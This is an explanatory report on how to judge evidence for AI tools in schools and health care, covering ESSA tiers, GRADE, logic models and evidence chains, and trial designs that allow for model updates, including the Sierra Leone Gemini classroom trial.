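In 2026 Instructure, an ed-tech company, and the nonprofit InnovateEDU examined 150 of the most-used tools in American schools between August and December 2025. Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* reported that 2% of the tools built for education reached Tier 1, 5% Tier 2, 14% Tier 3 and 19% Tier 4. The other 60% had no evidence that met the ESSA definitions. Among consumer tools that schools also use, 98% had no such evidence.

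Nearly half of the education tools with any qualifying evidence were therefore in Tier 4. According to the article, tools can qualify for that tier if their research is "planned or in progress". This is looser than the statute, which requires the research to be ongoing. The count covers popular tools of every kind, and AI tools may score differently.

Barnard, Fesler and Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a March 2026 review in which Stanford researchers found more than 800 relevant papers on AI but only 20 strong causal studies, meaning sound RCTs or quasi-experiments. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in American K–12 schools.

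In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised that total to 52 causal studies among 1,686 papers, with five of the new studies testing student tools in American K–12 schools. Of the 868 papers added, 201 were RCTs or quasi-experiments. A language model screened the papers first, researchers then read 97 of them, and 32 met criteria based on the Clearinghouse's handbook. Strong causal studies rose from about 2.4% of the collection to 3.1%, so most of the increase in their number comes from the growth of research overall.

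The studies also disagree, so a company that needs one favorable study can choose from several. In earlier experiments, Turkish high-school students and American undergraduates who used general-purpose chatbots later did worse without them. In newer experiments, American college students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on unaided tests. Walker and colleagues suspect that the results depend on whether students ask for explanations or finished work, but the evidence is exploratory. Where gains lasted beyond the session, researchers had followed students for only three days to a week.

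### Grading the method and the outcome separately

Andres and Whitmer (2025), in *The LEVI training Hub*, argue that the ESSA tiers miss critical stages in the development of AI tools. As an alternative, they built a two-axis matrix for the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute (LEVI), a research collaboration that aims to double the rate at which middle-school students learn mathematics. The first axis sorts research methods into five levels, from RCTs to qualitative studies and modeling. The second records what the research measured, chiefly gains in mathematics, students' engagement or the performance of the AI model.

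Suppose a company checks 500 of its tutor's hints and finds that 95% are correct. It also runs a large RCT and finds that students spend more time practicing with the tutor, but it doesn't measure whether they learn more mathematics. Under the ESSA tiers, the hint check could at most support a rationale. The RCT might earn Tier 1, because a "relevant outcome" is whatever the product is designed to improve, within the goals of the grant program. In a matrix like LEVI's, a buyer would see good evidence on engagement, some on the model and none on mathematics learning.

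The separation matters because engagement is a poor surrogate for learning. Walker and colleagues found that students often report better experiences with AI without learning more. The separation would also help after an update, since the company could recheck the hints within days and label the engagement result as coming from the old model.

The drawback of using two axes is that they no longer produce a single ranking. A district would need its own rule for deciding whether a correlational study of mathematics scores is more useful than an RCT of engagement.

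### Building evidence in stages

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, Alicea and McCormick propose studying AI tools in stages. They think schools are stuck in an "RCT or nothing" mindset, although RCTs are designed for stable products and developers keep changing theirs. Under their proposal, researchers would first test whether teachers can use a tool and compare design choices in quick cycles. Next they would test whether the tool changes the behavior it targets, such as how teachers plan lessons, and then whether students learn more. Large RCTs would begin only once the tool is stable, schools use it consistently and early results are good. They also think the research question should determine the method at each stage.

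Their main example of a faster method is the A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. In an ongoing study, the nonprofit Teaching Lab is comparing its standard AI coach for teachers with a version that emphasizes student-centered instruction. The software records how teachers respond, so researchers don't have to wait for classroom observations. If a developer assigns users to the versions at random, an A/B test is a small RCT, and one of the versions could be a new model. But the test shows only which version does better, so it won't reveal whether both leave students worse off than ordinary teaching would.

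Good results at an early stage can also hide harm at a later one. Earlier studies found that AI saved teachers time on lesson planning without lowering the quality of their materials. But a newer experiment that Walker and colleagues reviewed found that a teaching-support chatbot reduced achievement among students of lower-performing teachers.

One worry about staging is that a tool may never reach the last stage. A developer can always say that the tool is still changing, which will usually be true of products built on frontier models, and meanwhile its use spreads. Alicea and McCormick reply that staged research lays the foundation for RCTs rather than replacing them, and that it does not lower standards. They add that a state can't wait years for a study of a version that no longer exists.

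Their second point is right, but the first is only an intention, because they set no date or number of users by which the RCT must begin. Their condition that the tool be stable also conflicts with their own account of how AI tools develop. A firmer version of the proposal would tie each stage to the number of students using the tool, so that a company could keep changing its product but would need a trial to keep expanding.

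### ESSA and GRADE compared

The largest difference between ESSA and GRADE is how much evidence reviewers must consider. One qualifying study can earn a program Tier 1, while GRADE users rate all the relevant studies together. Suppose ten teams each run a sound trial of a useless tutor. At the usual 5% significance level, each trial has a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit by luck, so there is about a 22% chance that at least one will. A GRADE reviewer would pool the ten trials and find little or no effect. Under ESSA, the tutor's maker could cite just the trial that found a benefit. The Department's 2023 guidance advises educators to ask what most studies find, but the tier doesn't require it.

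GRADE users also rate harms as separate outcomes. Under ESSA, a harm counts against a program only if it affects a relevant outcome. If the imaginary tutor raised exam pass rates but made students worse at working alone, its company could argue that the tutor was designed only for the exam. Tier 4 requires no check for harm.

Both systems lower the grade when the people studied differ from the people who will use the product, but only GRADE users also lower it when the product studied differs from the one people will use.

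ESSA handles untested products better than GRADE does. Its Tier 4 allows a product to be used and requires that it be studied, at least in the statute, whereas a GRADE rating of very low certainty does neither. Tier 4 is usually the only tier that a month-old AI tool can meet. But nobody grades the rationale, so a logic model with good evidence for every step receives the same tier as a speculative diagram with a few citations.

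## Logic models and chains of evidence

A logic model sets out the steps by which a product should lead to an outcome. Nobody grades these steps under ESSA's Tier 4, but when there is no trial of a whole service, medical reviewers look for evidence on each step and rate that evidence. This approach suits AI products because a new AI model usually affects some steps much more than others.

### How to build a logic model

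*Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), a report from the education policy nonprofit Bellwether, divides a logic model into four parts. Inputs are resources, such as the tool, the staff and the time to learn the tool. Activities are what people do with those resources. Outputs are immediate, countable results, such as logins or minutes of use. Outcomes are later changes in students or teachers, such as better mathematics performance or lower staff turnover.

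In Bellwether's main example, the newer teachers at a school spend a lot of time writing lesson plans of uneven quality, and the school's leader considers an AI lesson planner. She first asks teachers how long they spend on planning and has department chairs rate sample lessons, so that she can measure any change. Teachers then use the planner to write lessons that match state standards. The outputs are the number of teachers who use it and the number of good lessons they produce. She hopes the outcomes will include teachers staying longer and students learning more.

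People often confuse outputs with outcomes. A company that reports how many hours its tool saves teachers has reported an output, and the school still doesn't know what they did with the time.

Measuring every box in the logic model does not show that one box led to the next. Suppose that after a year most teachers use the planner and test scores have risen. The rise may have come from a reading coach the school hired that year. To credit the planner, the leader needs evidence that teachers write better lessons with it than they would have without it, and that better lessons raise scores. These links are the arrows between the boxes, and a logic model becomes an evidence chain when each arrow has its own study.

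### Evidence chains in medicine

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that recommends for or against services such as cancer screening, draws a diagram called an analytic framework for each topic. Arrows for actions such as screening and treatment connect the population on the left to health outcomes on the right. Each arrow represents a question for the reviewers. Curved arrows lead to harms. One long arrow runs directly from the population to the health outcomes and usually represents RCTs of the whole service. If those trials are good enough, reviewers may not need the shorter arrows.

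Under the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, members rate the evidence on each question as convincing, adequate or inadequate, then rate their certainty about the whole service as high, moderate or low. If there are no adequate direct trials and the chain of evidence has a clear gap, certainty is low, no matter how good the evidence is elsewhere. For example, strong evidence that a scan finds tumors can't make up for missing evidence that early treatment helps.

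A chain of evidence can also fail when its links look sound. For cognitive impairment screening, the Task Force found adequate evidence that some treatments improved some measures. It still judged the evidence of benefit inadequate because it found little evidence that the improvements mattered to patients and lacked data on outcomes such as how patients and families make decisions.

Australia adapted these frameworks for diagnostic tests in 2005. A test helps patients mainly by changing their treatment, so when there is no direct trial, evaluators link three kinds of evidence: how accurate the test is, whether doctors treat patients differently because of it, and whether that treatment works. *Guidelines for preparing* (2024), from MSAC, the committee that advises on public funding for tests, has separate chapters on accuracy and on changes in treatment.

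Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013) explain in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests* that evaluators who build such a chain have to assume that the patients the new test identifies are like the patients in the treatment trials. If the new test is about as accurate as the old one, this is reasonable, and evaluators can skip the third link. But a more accurate test may find milder or earlier disease, which the trials never covered, so the chain of evidence for a better test can be weaker. Something similar can happen with a more capable AI model if people start to bring it problems that they never brought to the old one.

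Merlin and colleagues reviewed 89 Australian evaluations. Evaluators used all three links in 61% of them and reported difficulties with the method in 25%. The most common difficulty was that they had no reliable way to tell who had the disease, so they couldn't be sure of the first link.

Many assessments of medical tests stop at accuracy, the first link in the chain of evidence. *Linking the evidence* covers 149 assessments from eight countries; 48% of them reported only accuracy, and 11% also reported health outcomes. Yet *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) studied seven agencies in depth, and all seven agree that accuracy alone is not enough. None of them explains what to do when a chain of evidence and a direct trial disagree. If both concern the same product, the trial should normally take precedence, and the chain can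 help to show which step failed. With AI, the trial will often concern an older version, which makes it much less clear which evidence should take precedence.

### The Playbook's four levels and FarmerChat

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) applies a similar chain to AI products in poorer countries. The chain has four levels, each with a minimum evaluation.

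At the model level, developers write at least 30 to 50 realistic test questions with ideal answers, have experts review the system's responses, and set pass marks, including one for safety. At the product level, they count how many people try the product and how many come back. At the user level, they combine a measure of behavior with a short questionnaire, check the results against something outside the app, and watch for at least one early sign of harm. At the impact level, researchers compare people who have the product with people who don't, using one frozen version or a few versions.

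*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, sets out an earlier form of the four levels and advises funders not to demand impact studies too early. A chatbot that gives bad advice or that nobody uses will probably not raise anyone's income, so waiting saves money. One study can also cover several levels. In an RCT in Brazil, students who used an AI platform called Letrus wrote more essays, received better feedback and scored higher on national writing tests. Because the researchers measured the intermediate steps as well as the test scores, they had some evidence of how the platform worked.

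The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* applies the levels to FarmerChat, which gives advice on crops and livestock to about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. One of the post's two authors runs Digital Green, the organization behind FarmerChat.

| Level | Question | Published result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the system perform as intended? | Fine-tuning raised average recall on a crop-advice benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5 | Benchmark |
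| Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Sign-up completion rose 21% when the app dropped its lengthy registration; queries rose 31% when a phone company waived data charges | Usage data |
| User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | About seven in ten users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on its advice | Self-report |
| Impact | Do farmers end up better off? | None yet; RCTs under way when the post appeared | None |

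Recall is the share of the correct material that the system retrieves, so on average FarmerChat may still miss almost half of it. Recall also doesn't count wrong advice. The product figures show that more people signed up and asked questions, but not that they acted on the answers.

The link between using the app and acting on its advice therefore rests on self-report. Respondents may say what they think the survey's sponsor hopes to hear, and farmers who gave up on the app were probably less likely to answer. Even if every answer was accurate, some respondents would have done the same without FarmerChat. The Kenyan women who gave the app high recommendation scores were also reporting their own opinions. The post claims only that the survey helps to justify the cost of an RCT, which is about as much as the survey can support.

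### The arithmetic of a chain

The probability that a whole chain holds is the probability of the first link, times the probability of the second if the first holds, times the probability of the third if the first two hold, and so on. For four links:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the school district from earlier sections has no trial of its AI tutor and instead builds a chain of evidence for version 3. The probabilities below are invented, but in practice they would be judgments based on a study of each link.

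| Link | Claim | Probability, given the links above | Time to retest a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | At least 95% of the tutor's hints are correct | 0.95 | Two days, to check 500 hints |
| 2. Product | Most students use it for 30 minutes a week | 0.80 | Several weeks of usage records |
| 3. User | Those students solve more problems themselves | 0.70 | Days for transcripts, a term for habits |
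| 4. Impact | The extra practice raises exam pass rates | 0.75 | A school year |

Multiplying the probabilities that each link holds gives 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.40. The chain as a whole is therefore more likely to fail than to hold, even though each link will probably hold.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier links hold. Suppose instead that four teams had each studied one link in isolation and arrived at the same four numbers. The chance that all four links hold could then be as high as 70%, if the other links always hold when the weakest one does, or as low as 20%, if no two links ever fail together. Narrowing that range requires studying how the links depend on one another.

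The probability that the tutor raises pass rates may be higher than 40%, because it might raise them in a way that isn't in the chain. For example, teachers might use its records to spot struggling students. If there is a 10% chance of success by some other route when the chain fails, the probability rises to 46%.

The reasoning is reversed for harm. Breaking one link blocks only one path to harm, which is a recurring difficulty for safety cases.

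Now the developer replaces version 3 with version 4. The district checks 500 new hints within two days and finds them good enough to raise the first probability to 0.99. If it assumes that the other three links carry over, the probability of the whole chain rises from 40% to 42%. Even certainty about the hints would leave it at 42%, because most of the doubt lies in the other three links.

But suppose version 4 also gives away the answer sooner. Students might then solve fewer problems themselves, and the third probability might fall to 0.50. The probability of the whole chain would drop to 30%, and the hint check would not detect the drop.

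The district could get a warning almost as quickly by reading a few hundred transcripts and counting how often each version reveals the answer before the student tries. That wouldn't show how students' habits will change over a term, but it would test the part of the third link that depends most on the model. The fourth link takes longest to test and is probably the safest to carry over, because it mostly concerns how practice helps students. The second link is harder to judge, because students may like a new version or get bored with it.

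The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* similarly recommends rapid tests for the immediate effects of changes and regular evaluations of medium- and long-term outcomes.

### How chains fail

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed the best-known failure of a surrogate outcome. People with irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats looked like a good surrogate for preventing deaths.

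According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs and then randomized only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so the first link in the chain had already held for everyone in the comparison. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

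The extra beats did predict death. But a treatment can improve a predictor and still make the outcome worse, if it also affects the outcome in some other way. Only trials that measure both can show for sure whether improving the predictor improves the outcome. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a surrogate supported by such trials. They had amply shown that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks, so makers of new blood pressure drugs needed to show only that their drugs lowered it. In general, the Task Force thinks it "very unlikely" that evidence linking a surrogate to a health outcome will earn its top rating.

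CAST also raises the question of who produces the evidence for each link. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the case is an example of massive bias from the drug industry's sponsorship and not simply a failure of reasoning from mechanisms. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, since they usually run the model and product tests themselves.

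For AI products, the tempting surrogates are benchmark scores and time spent in the app. The Playbook warns that no single measure from the lower levels reliably predicts long-term outcomes, and suggests combining several into an index. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* advises developers to check such measures against an impact evaluation where they can. There are few to check against, because, as J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* notes, completed studies are scarce. An index that worked for one version may also fail for the next. If students chat longer with version 4 because it is funnier, the index will go up whether or not they learn more. (High scores on biology benchmarks can likewise fail to translate into success in a laboratory.)

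Chains also fail when they leave out a path to harm. The tutor's 30 minutes a week might come out of students' reading time. All four links could then hold while reading scores fell, and an evaluation that followed the chain only to the mathematics exam would miss the drop. This has happened with other programs. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* cites a British school-improvement program, Achievement for All, whose trial found adverse effects on academic outcomes such as reading progress.

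Some researchers now draw a second diagram, called a dark logic model, of the ways a program could do harm. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a trial protocol for a program of volunteer health champions, describes how researchers listed possible harms by category before the trial began. They considered how local agencies might interact in unexpected ways, looked at what had happened in similar programs, and consulted people who knew the area. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* pairs an ordinary logic model with a dark one for hospital care in patients' homes.

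Reviewers can sometimes establish without a trial that a harm will occur. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 people. If the follow-up is a biopsy, some of those 495 will probably suffer complications for no benefit. The Task Force reasons this way when it lacks direct evidence on harms.

Finally, the evidence for different links may come from different populations. FarmerChat's recall figure comes from a benchmark of crop questions, its 31% rise in queries comes from a partnership with one phone company, and its survey comes from Kenya. All three could be accurate without describing the same farmers. The farmers who act on the advice may grow the crops on which the model does worst. When evidence comes from an unusual group, the Task Force sometimes treats the result as a bound. For example, it judged that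 studies of screening male smokers at academic hospitals for abdominal aortic aneurysm (a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery) probably showed the most benefit that ordinary clinics could expect.

### The dispute over Bellwether's report

Bellwether recommends logic models because it thinks schools buy AI tools for bad reasons. Some vendors told it that districts give more weight to what their peers use than to evidence. If developers have to write down which problem a tool solves and what should change as a result, they will find it harder to sell a tool that doesn't solve a problem. Bellwether also wants schools to choose outcome measures before a pilot begins and to include expectations of evidence in procurement. It still considers RCTs essential, though it concedes that rapid changes in AI models make them harder to plan.

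In *NEPC Review*, written for the National Education Policy Center, Robinson (2025) agrees with Bellwether's report that login counts are weak evidence of learning and that schools are vulnerable to hype, but calls the report a "promotional document". Robinson objects that it relies on interviews without explaining how Bellwether chose the interviewees or analyzed their answers. Robinson also argues that the report assumes schools should adopt AI, addresses only how to measure the results, and ignores research on the weaknesses of logic models, including their neglect of dark logic.

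Robinson is right about harm. Bellwether warns that some tools may undermine learning, but its diagrams leave out that risk. All the outcomes it lists for the lesson planner are benefits. New teachers who rely on the planner might never learn to plan a lesson, and nothing in the example would lead the school to check for this.

The complaint about the interviews is fair but less important, since the case for writing down assumptions doesn't depend on whom Bellwether interviewed. A bigger problem is that Bellwether claims to use "proven evaluation methods" but offers no evidence that schools with logic models choose better tools, though Robinson also offers no evidence that they choose worse ones.

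Robinson has a point that Bellwether takes AI's value for granted, but overstates it. A school that collects baseline data and sets outcome measures in advance could discover that the planner doesn't work. But the leader in the example never considers a bank of ready-made lessons or a mentor for new teachers, either of which might solve the same problem.

A more basic weakness is that Bellwether gives much more attention to measuring the boxes in its diagram than to testing the arrows between them. In one of its examples, classrooms piloting Coursemojo, an AI teaching assistant, improved more on state tests than their districts did on average. But the teachers in the pilot may have been more enthusiastic or better than their colleagues, which could explain the difference. Schools could keep Bellwether's diagram and address much of Robinson's criticism by adding the paths to harm and asking,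 at each arrow, what would have happened without the tool.

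## Trial designs that allow for model updates

Researchers usually freeze a product during an RCT so that it is clear which version they tested. Several designs allow some changes. They differ in what researchers randomize, what may change during the study, and what the result applies to.

### Two designs from digital health

Health apps change constantly, so digital health researchers faced this problem years before chatbots. In 2013 a group led by David Mohr of Northwestern University proposed continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies (CEEBIT). Under CEEBIT, according to *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, an organization with several apps for the same problem allocates patients among them, analyzes the results as they arrive and drops any app that proves inferior. During the evaluation, developers can revise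 the apps and researchers can change who is eligible.

CEEBIT compares apps with one another, so unless some patients get no app, the best-performing app may still have little or no benefit. An organization that acts on early results will also sometimes drop a good app that performed poorly at first by chance.

*Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) proposed testing the idea behind an app instead of one version of it. Researchers first write a "principle statement", which lists the app's aim, its strategies for changing behavior and any features that are essential to the test. They then randomly assign people to the app or a comparison, as usual. Everything in the statement stays fixed, and developers may improve the rest.

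For example, a trial of the diet app MyFitnessPal might test whether goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback help people lose weight. Developers could add a barcode scanner during the trial, since it only makes logging food easier. Adding social networking would be a problem, because advice and pressure from other users are new strategies that could cause weight loss on their own.

Researchers need data to decide how to improve an app during a trial, but they may be tempted to keep changing it until the trial succeeds. Mohr and colleagues suggest letting researchers see how people use the app while hiding the comparison group's results. When researchers have to choose between two fixes, Mohr and colleagues would accept a 50% significance level instead of the usual 5%, as long as nobody treats the choice as a general finding.

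The final result averages the effects of all the versions that participants used. That is reasonable when changes are small, and Mohr and colleagues expected most to be minor and infrequent, but a new AI model can alter every reply at once. Suppose the imaginary tutor's principle is that students attempt a problem before they see the answer. If version 4 reveals answers sooner, it breaks that principle even though the developer redesigned nothing. Researchers would need to check each new model against the principle statement before using it in the trial.

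### The Sierra Leone trial

The classroom trial in Sierra Leone was in effect a trial of principles. Google and Fab AI, which led the evaluation, randomized 48 mathematics classrooms with 1,763 students in 12 schools (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Teachers in half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in the Gemini app, in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons. Students worked with Gemini in pairs, and their teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. An outside company wrote and scored the tests.

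Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who started out stronger benefited more. The evidence of a gain is not overwhelming, since the trial's p-value was 0.029 and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects.

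On November 18, 2025, Google updated the app, so students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google deliberately allowed the update because an ordinary classroom would also get the newest version. The trial therefore tested teachers, pair work and whatever model Gemini was running together, and the effect of that combination is probably what an education ministry most needs to know.

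The trial doesn't show how much each model contributed to the gain. The gain could have built up evenly or come entirely from the first six weeks. Because every classroom changed models at the same time and students took tests only at the start and end, the test scores can't distinguish between these possibilities. Across the whole trial, 76.4% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and 2.1% gave direct solutions. Google saved the conversations, so comparing these figures before and after the model changed on November 18 would at least show whether the new model taught differently.

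### Platform trials, phased rollouts and A/B tests

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends that trials of clinical AI borrow from platform trials. In a platform trial, researchers randomly assign people to one of several treatments or to a shared comparison group, and can add or drop treatments without starting a new trial. One platform trial, Britain's RECOVERY trial of covid-19 treatments, began in March 2020 and had shown by June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or ventilators.

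In a platform trial of the tutor, each new version could be a new arm. Researchers would estimate each version's effect against comparison students who joined in the same months. If they also used earlier comparison students, the spread of free chatbots would distort the result. Suppose chatbots raise the comparison group's pass rate from 54% to 56%, and 61% of version 4's students pass. The current effect is 5 points, but pooling equal numbers of earlier and current comparison students would make it look like 6.

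Platform trials can't reliably test a model version that is replaced before enough participants enroll. For example, if 400 students join each month and a version lasts four months, 1,600 students can take part in the comparison. That gives researchers only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true 6-point effect.

In a phased rollout, every site eventually gets the product, and researchers randomize when each one starts. This suits a district that has already decided to buy the tutor but can't train all its teachers at once. Researchers compare schools that have started with schools that are still waiting. If the developer updates the tutor halfway through, all the schools that have it change together, and the new model's effect becomes hard to distinguish from the effect of longer use. Researchers can phase in the update as well, giving schools version 4 in random order while others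 keep version 3, but the developer then has to keep both versions running.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) adds groups that lose the tool at randomly chosen times. Suppose doctors make the right decision for 70% of patients unaided, 78% when they first get an AI tool, 74% after three months with it, and 66% when they then lose it. The initial gain of 8 points shrinks to 4 as the doctors get used to the tool, and their unaided skill falls by 4 points. An ordinary trial would find only the remaining 4-point gain and miss the loss of skill.

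Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of AI tools and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behavior. Their own trial design assumes the algorithm stays fixed. If the model were updated during a trial, both the new model and the doctors' growing experience would affect the results measured afterward.

Developers can usually keep the old and new versions fixed for a few weeks while a randomized A/B test compares them, but they are tempted to keep looking at the results. An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate if they look once, but about 19% if they look ten times as the data build up and stop at the first significant result.

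Sequential statistics let a developer check results repeatedly during a trial. One method works like a series of bets. The developer pairs each student on the new version with one on the old, and ignores pairs in which both pass or both fail. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and, for each remaining pair, bets 20% of the current total at even odds that the student on the new version is the one who passed. If the new version is no better, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the developer can check after every pair and stop at $20, concluding that the new version is better. If the new version's student passes in 60% of the remaining pairs, reaching $20 takes about 150 of them on average.

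The protection covers one comparison at a time, so a developer who tests 20 worthless updates this way may still adopt one because of a chance result. Checking the results often also saves little time when the outcome is measured by an exam at the end of the year.

### Estimating the effect of a model that was not in the trial

All of these designs require testing the new model in a trial. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) instead shows what we can learn about a model from an earlier trial that did not include it.

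One of their examples is software that alerts doctors to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers randomly assign whole hospitals to one of several models or to no alerts. For each patient, X stands for the inputs, such as vital signs, A for the output (alert or no alert) and Y for the outcome, such as survival. The same inputs always produce the same output, so A = π(X), where π is the model. M is the model's overall performance, for example its accuracy. The outcome depends on all three, plus chance:

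Y = f(A, X, M, chance)

Chen and Oberst include M because doctors respond less to alerts from a model that often raises false alarms. They want the average of Y if hospitals used a new model, and they make four assumptions:

- A model affects outcomes only through its outputs and its overall performance.
- For a given output, better performance never makes the outcome worse.
- One output is neutral, such as no alert, and doctors who receive it act as they would without a model.
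- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

For each type of patient, researchers can then look for similar patients in the trial who received the output the new model would give.

| New model's output | Similar patients who received it in the trial | Lowest possible average outcome | Highest possible average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | Some, in any group | Their average | Their average |
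| Alert | Some, from an equally good model | Their average | Their average |
| Alert | Some, but only from worse models | Their average | The maximum |
| Alert | Some, but only from better models | The minimum | Their average |
| Alert | None | The minimum | The maximum |

Averaging each of the last two columns over all patients gives a lower and an upper bound. Chen and Oberst prove that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions, provided researchers use the trial models closest in performance to the new model.

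Suppose the trial compared one model with no alerts, and the new model is more accurate. Per 1,000 patients, and ignoring sampling error, the results might be:

| Which model alerts | Patients | What happened in the trial | Survivors with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 880 | 95% survived without an alert | 836 |
| Both | 80 | 70% survived with an alert | 56 to 80 |
| Only the old one | 20 | 60% survived in hospitals without alerts | 12 |
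| Only the new one | 20 | Nobody received an alert | 0 to 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 904 to 948 |

In this trial, 921 patients per 1,000 survived with the old model and 908 survived without alerts, so the old model saved 13 lives. The two models agree on 96% of patients, but the new model's effect is unknown for 20 patients, so it could be better than the old model or worse than no alerts. Agreement between models is useful only if the number of patients they disagree on is small compared with the number of lives saved.

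Chen and Oberst accept that their bounds are pessimistic and suggest that researchers might sometimes assume an alert does no harm. If 16 of the last 20 patients survived without an alert, that assumption raises the lower bound from 904 to 920. The new model would then be better than no alerts, though still not clearly better than the old model.

Skipping this work and choosing the more accurate model would be a mistake. In a simulation, Chen and Oberst compared two models that were not in the trial. With the values they chose, the first model is correct for 62.5% of patients and the second for 47.5%, yet survival is 48% with the first and 71% with the second. The first model is more accurate partly because it flags obvious cases that doctors were already watching.

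The second assumption, that better performance never hurts, is doubtful for safety. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic model because it is usually right may be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from it. If the trial included two models, researchers can test the assumption by comparing outcomes for patients on whom both models gave the same output. If those patients do worse with the better model, the assumption is false. But this test compares averages, so it could miss a few serious mistakes among many correct outputs.

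Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial, partly to make such tests possible. CGD has also proposed adding a third group with a cheaper model to some trials, to show what a government could afford at scale.

A design called BRIDGE, from *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025), could fill the gap in the example. Researchers reuse the old data for patients on whom the two models agree, and recruit new patients only where the models disagree. To enroll 400 patients on whom the models disagree, the hospitals in the example would have to run both models on about 10,000 patients. Researchers who reuse the old data must still assume that an alert from the new model has the same effect as one from the old model.

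### Free-form text and the Amira trial

It is easy to check whether two alert models agree because an alert is either on or off. Two chatbots rarely give the same reply word for word, and one chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. To compare them, researchers could sort the replies into categories, which for the symptom chatbot might be waiting, seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department.

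The first assumption would fail if replies in the same category had different effects, which can happen if one is more reassuring or doesn't give the advice until its fourth paragraph. In a conversation, the patient's second message also depends on the chatbot's first reply, so after one exchange the two models are no longer answering the same question.

Boston University chose Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud and gives them immediate feedback, from 32 applicants for an independent RCT (Boston University, 2026). In March 2026, a team that included computer scientists, biostatisticians and special-education researchers was still designing the trial. The team planned to combine usage data with separate analyses for English learners and students with disabilities, but had not announced a rule for handling updates to Amira's model.

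Whether a child misread a word is close to a yes-or-no judgment. If the team keeps recordings, it could run a later version of Amira on them and count how often the two versions disagree. This would test Amira's detection of misread words but not its teaching, because different feedback would change what the child reads next.

### Whether RCTs are too slow

Fosset and colleagues call conventional RCTs ill-suited to clinical AI because the trials are static and take too long. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* gives a figure of up to 17 years for the whole process from first research to full implementation, of which the trial is only one part. The Sierra Leone trial needed nine weeks in the classroom, but Ghahramani (2026) announced the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* eight months after the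 first lesson.

IDinsight, a research organization that evaluates development programs, argues against abandoning randomized controlled trials. It proposes that developers let a product stabilize and then run a full trial against a group without the product. They would then use A/B tests to compare each update with the version before it, and add any improvements to the original effect to keep a rough running total of the product's effect. Once the users, the product or its alternatives have changed enough, they would run another full trial.

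The running total soon becomes unreliable. Suppose the tutor trial with 4,000 students found a gain of 6 points, and three A/B tests of the same size each found a further gain of 1 point. The total is 9 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15, twice as wide as the original trial's. The total is also probably too high, because developers keep the versions that looked better, and some of those looked better by chance. IDinsight concedes that adding effects together requires strong assumptions, which become harder to defend with time, but it does not say how much change should trigger a new trial.

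IDinsight still has the better argument, because A/B tests alone can't show whether the first version helped or harmed anyone. Fosset and colleagues also want causal evidence, from trials that adapt as the product changes, so their objection is to RCTs that run for years without letting the product change.

### What to record about versions

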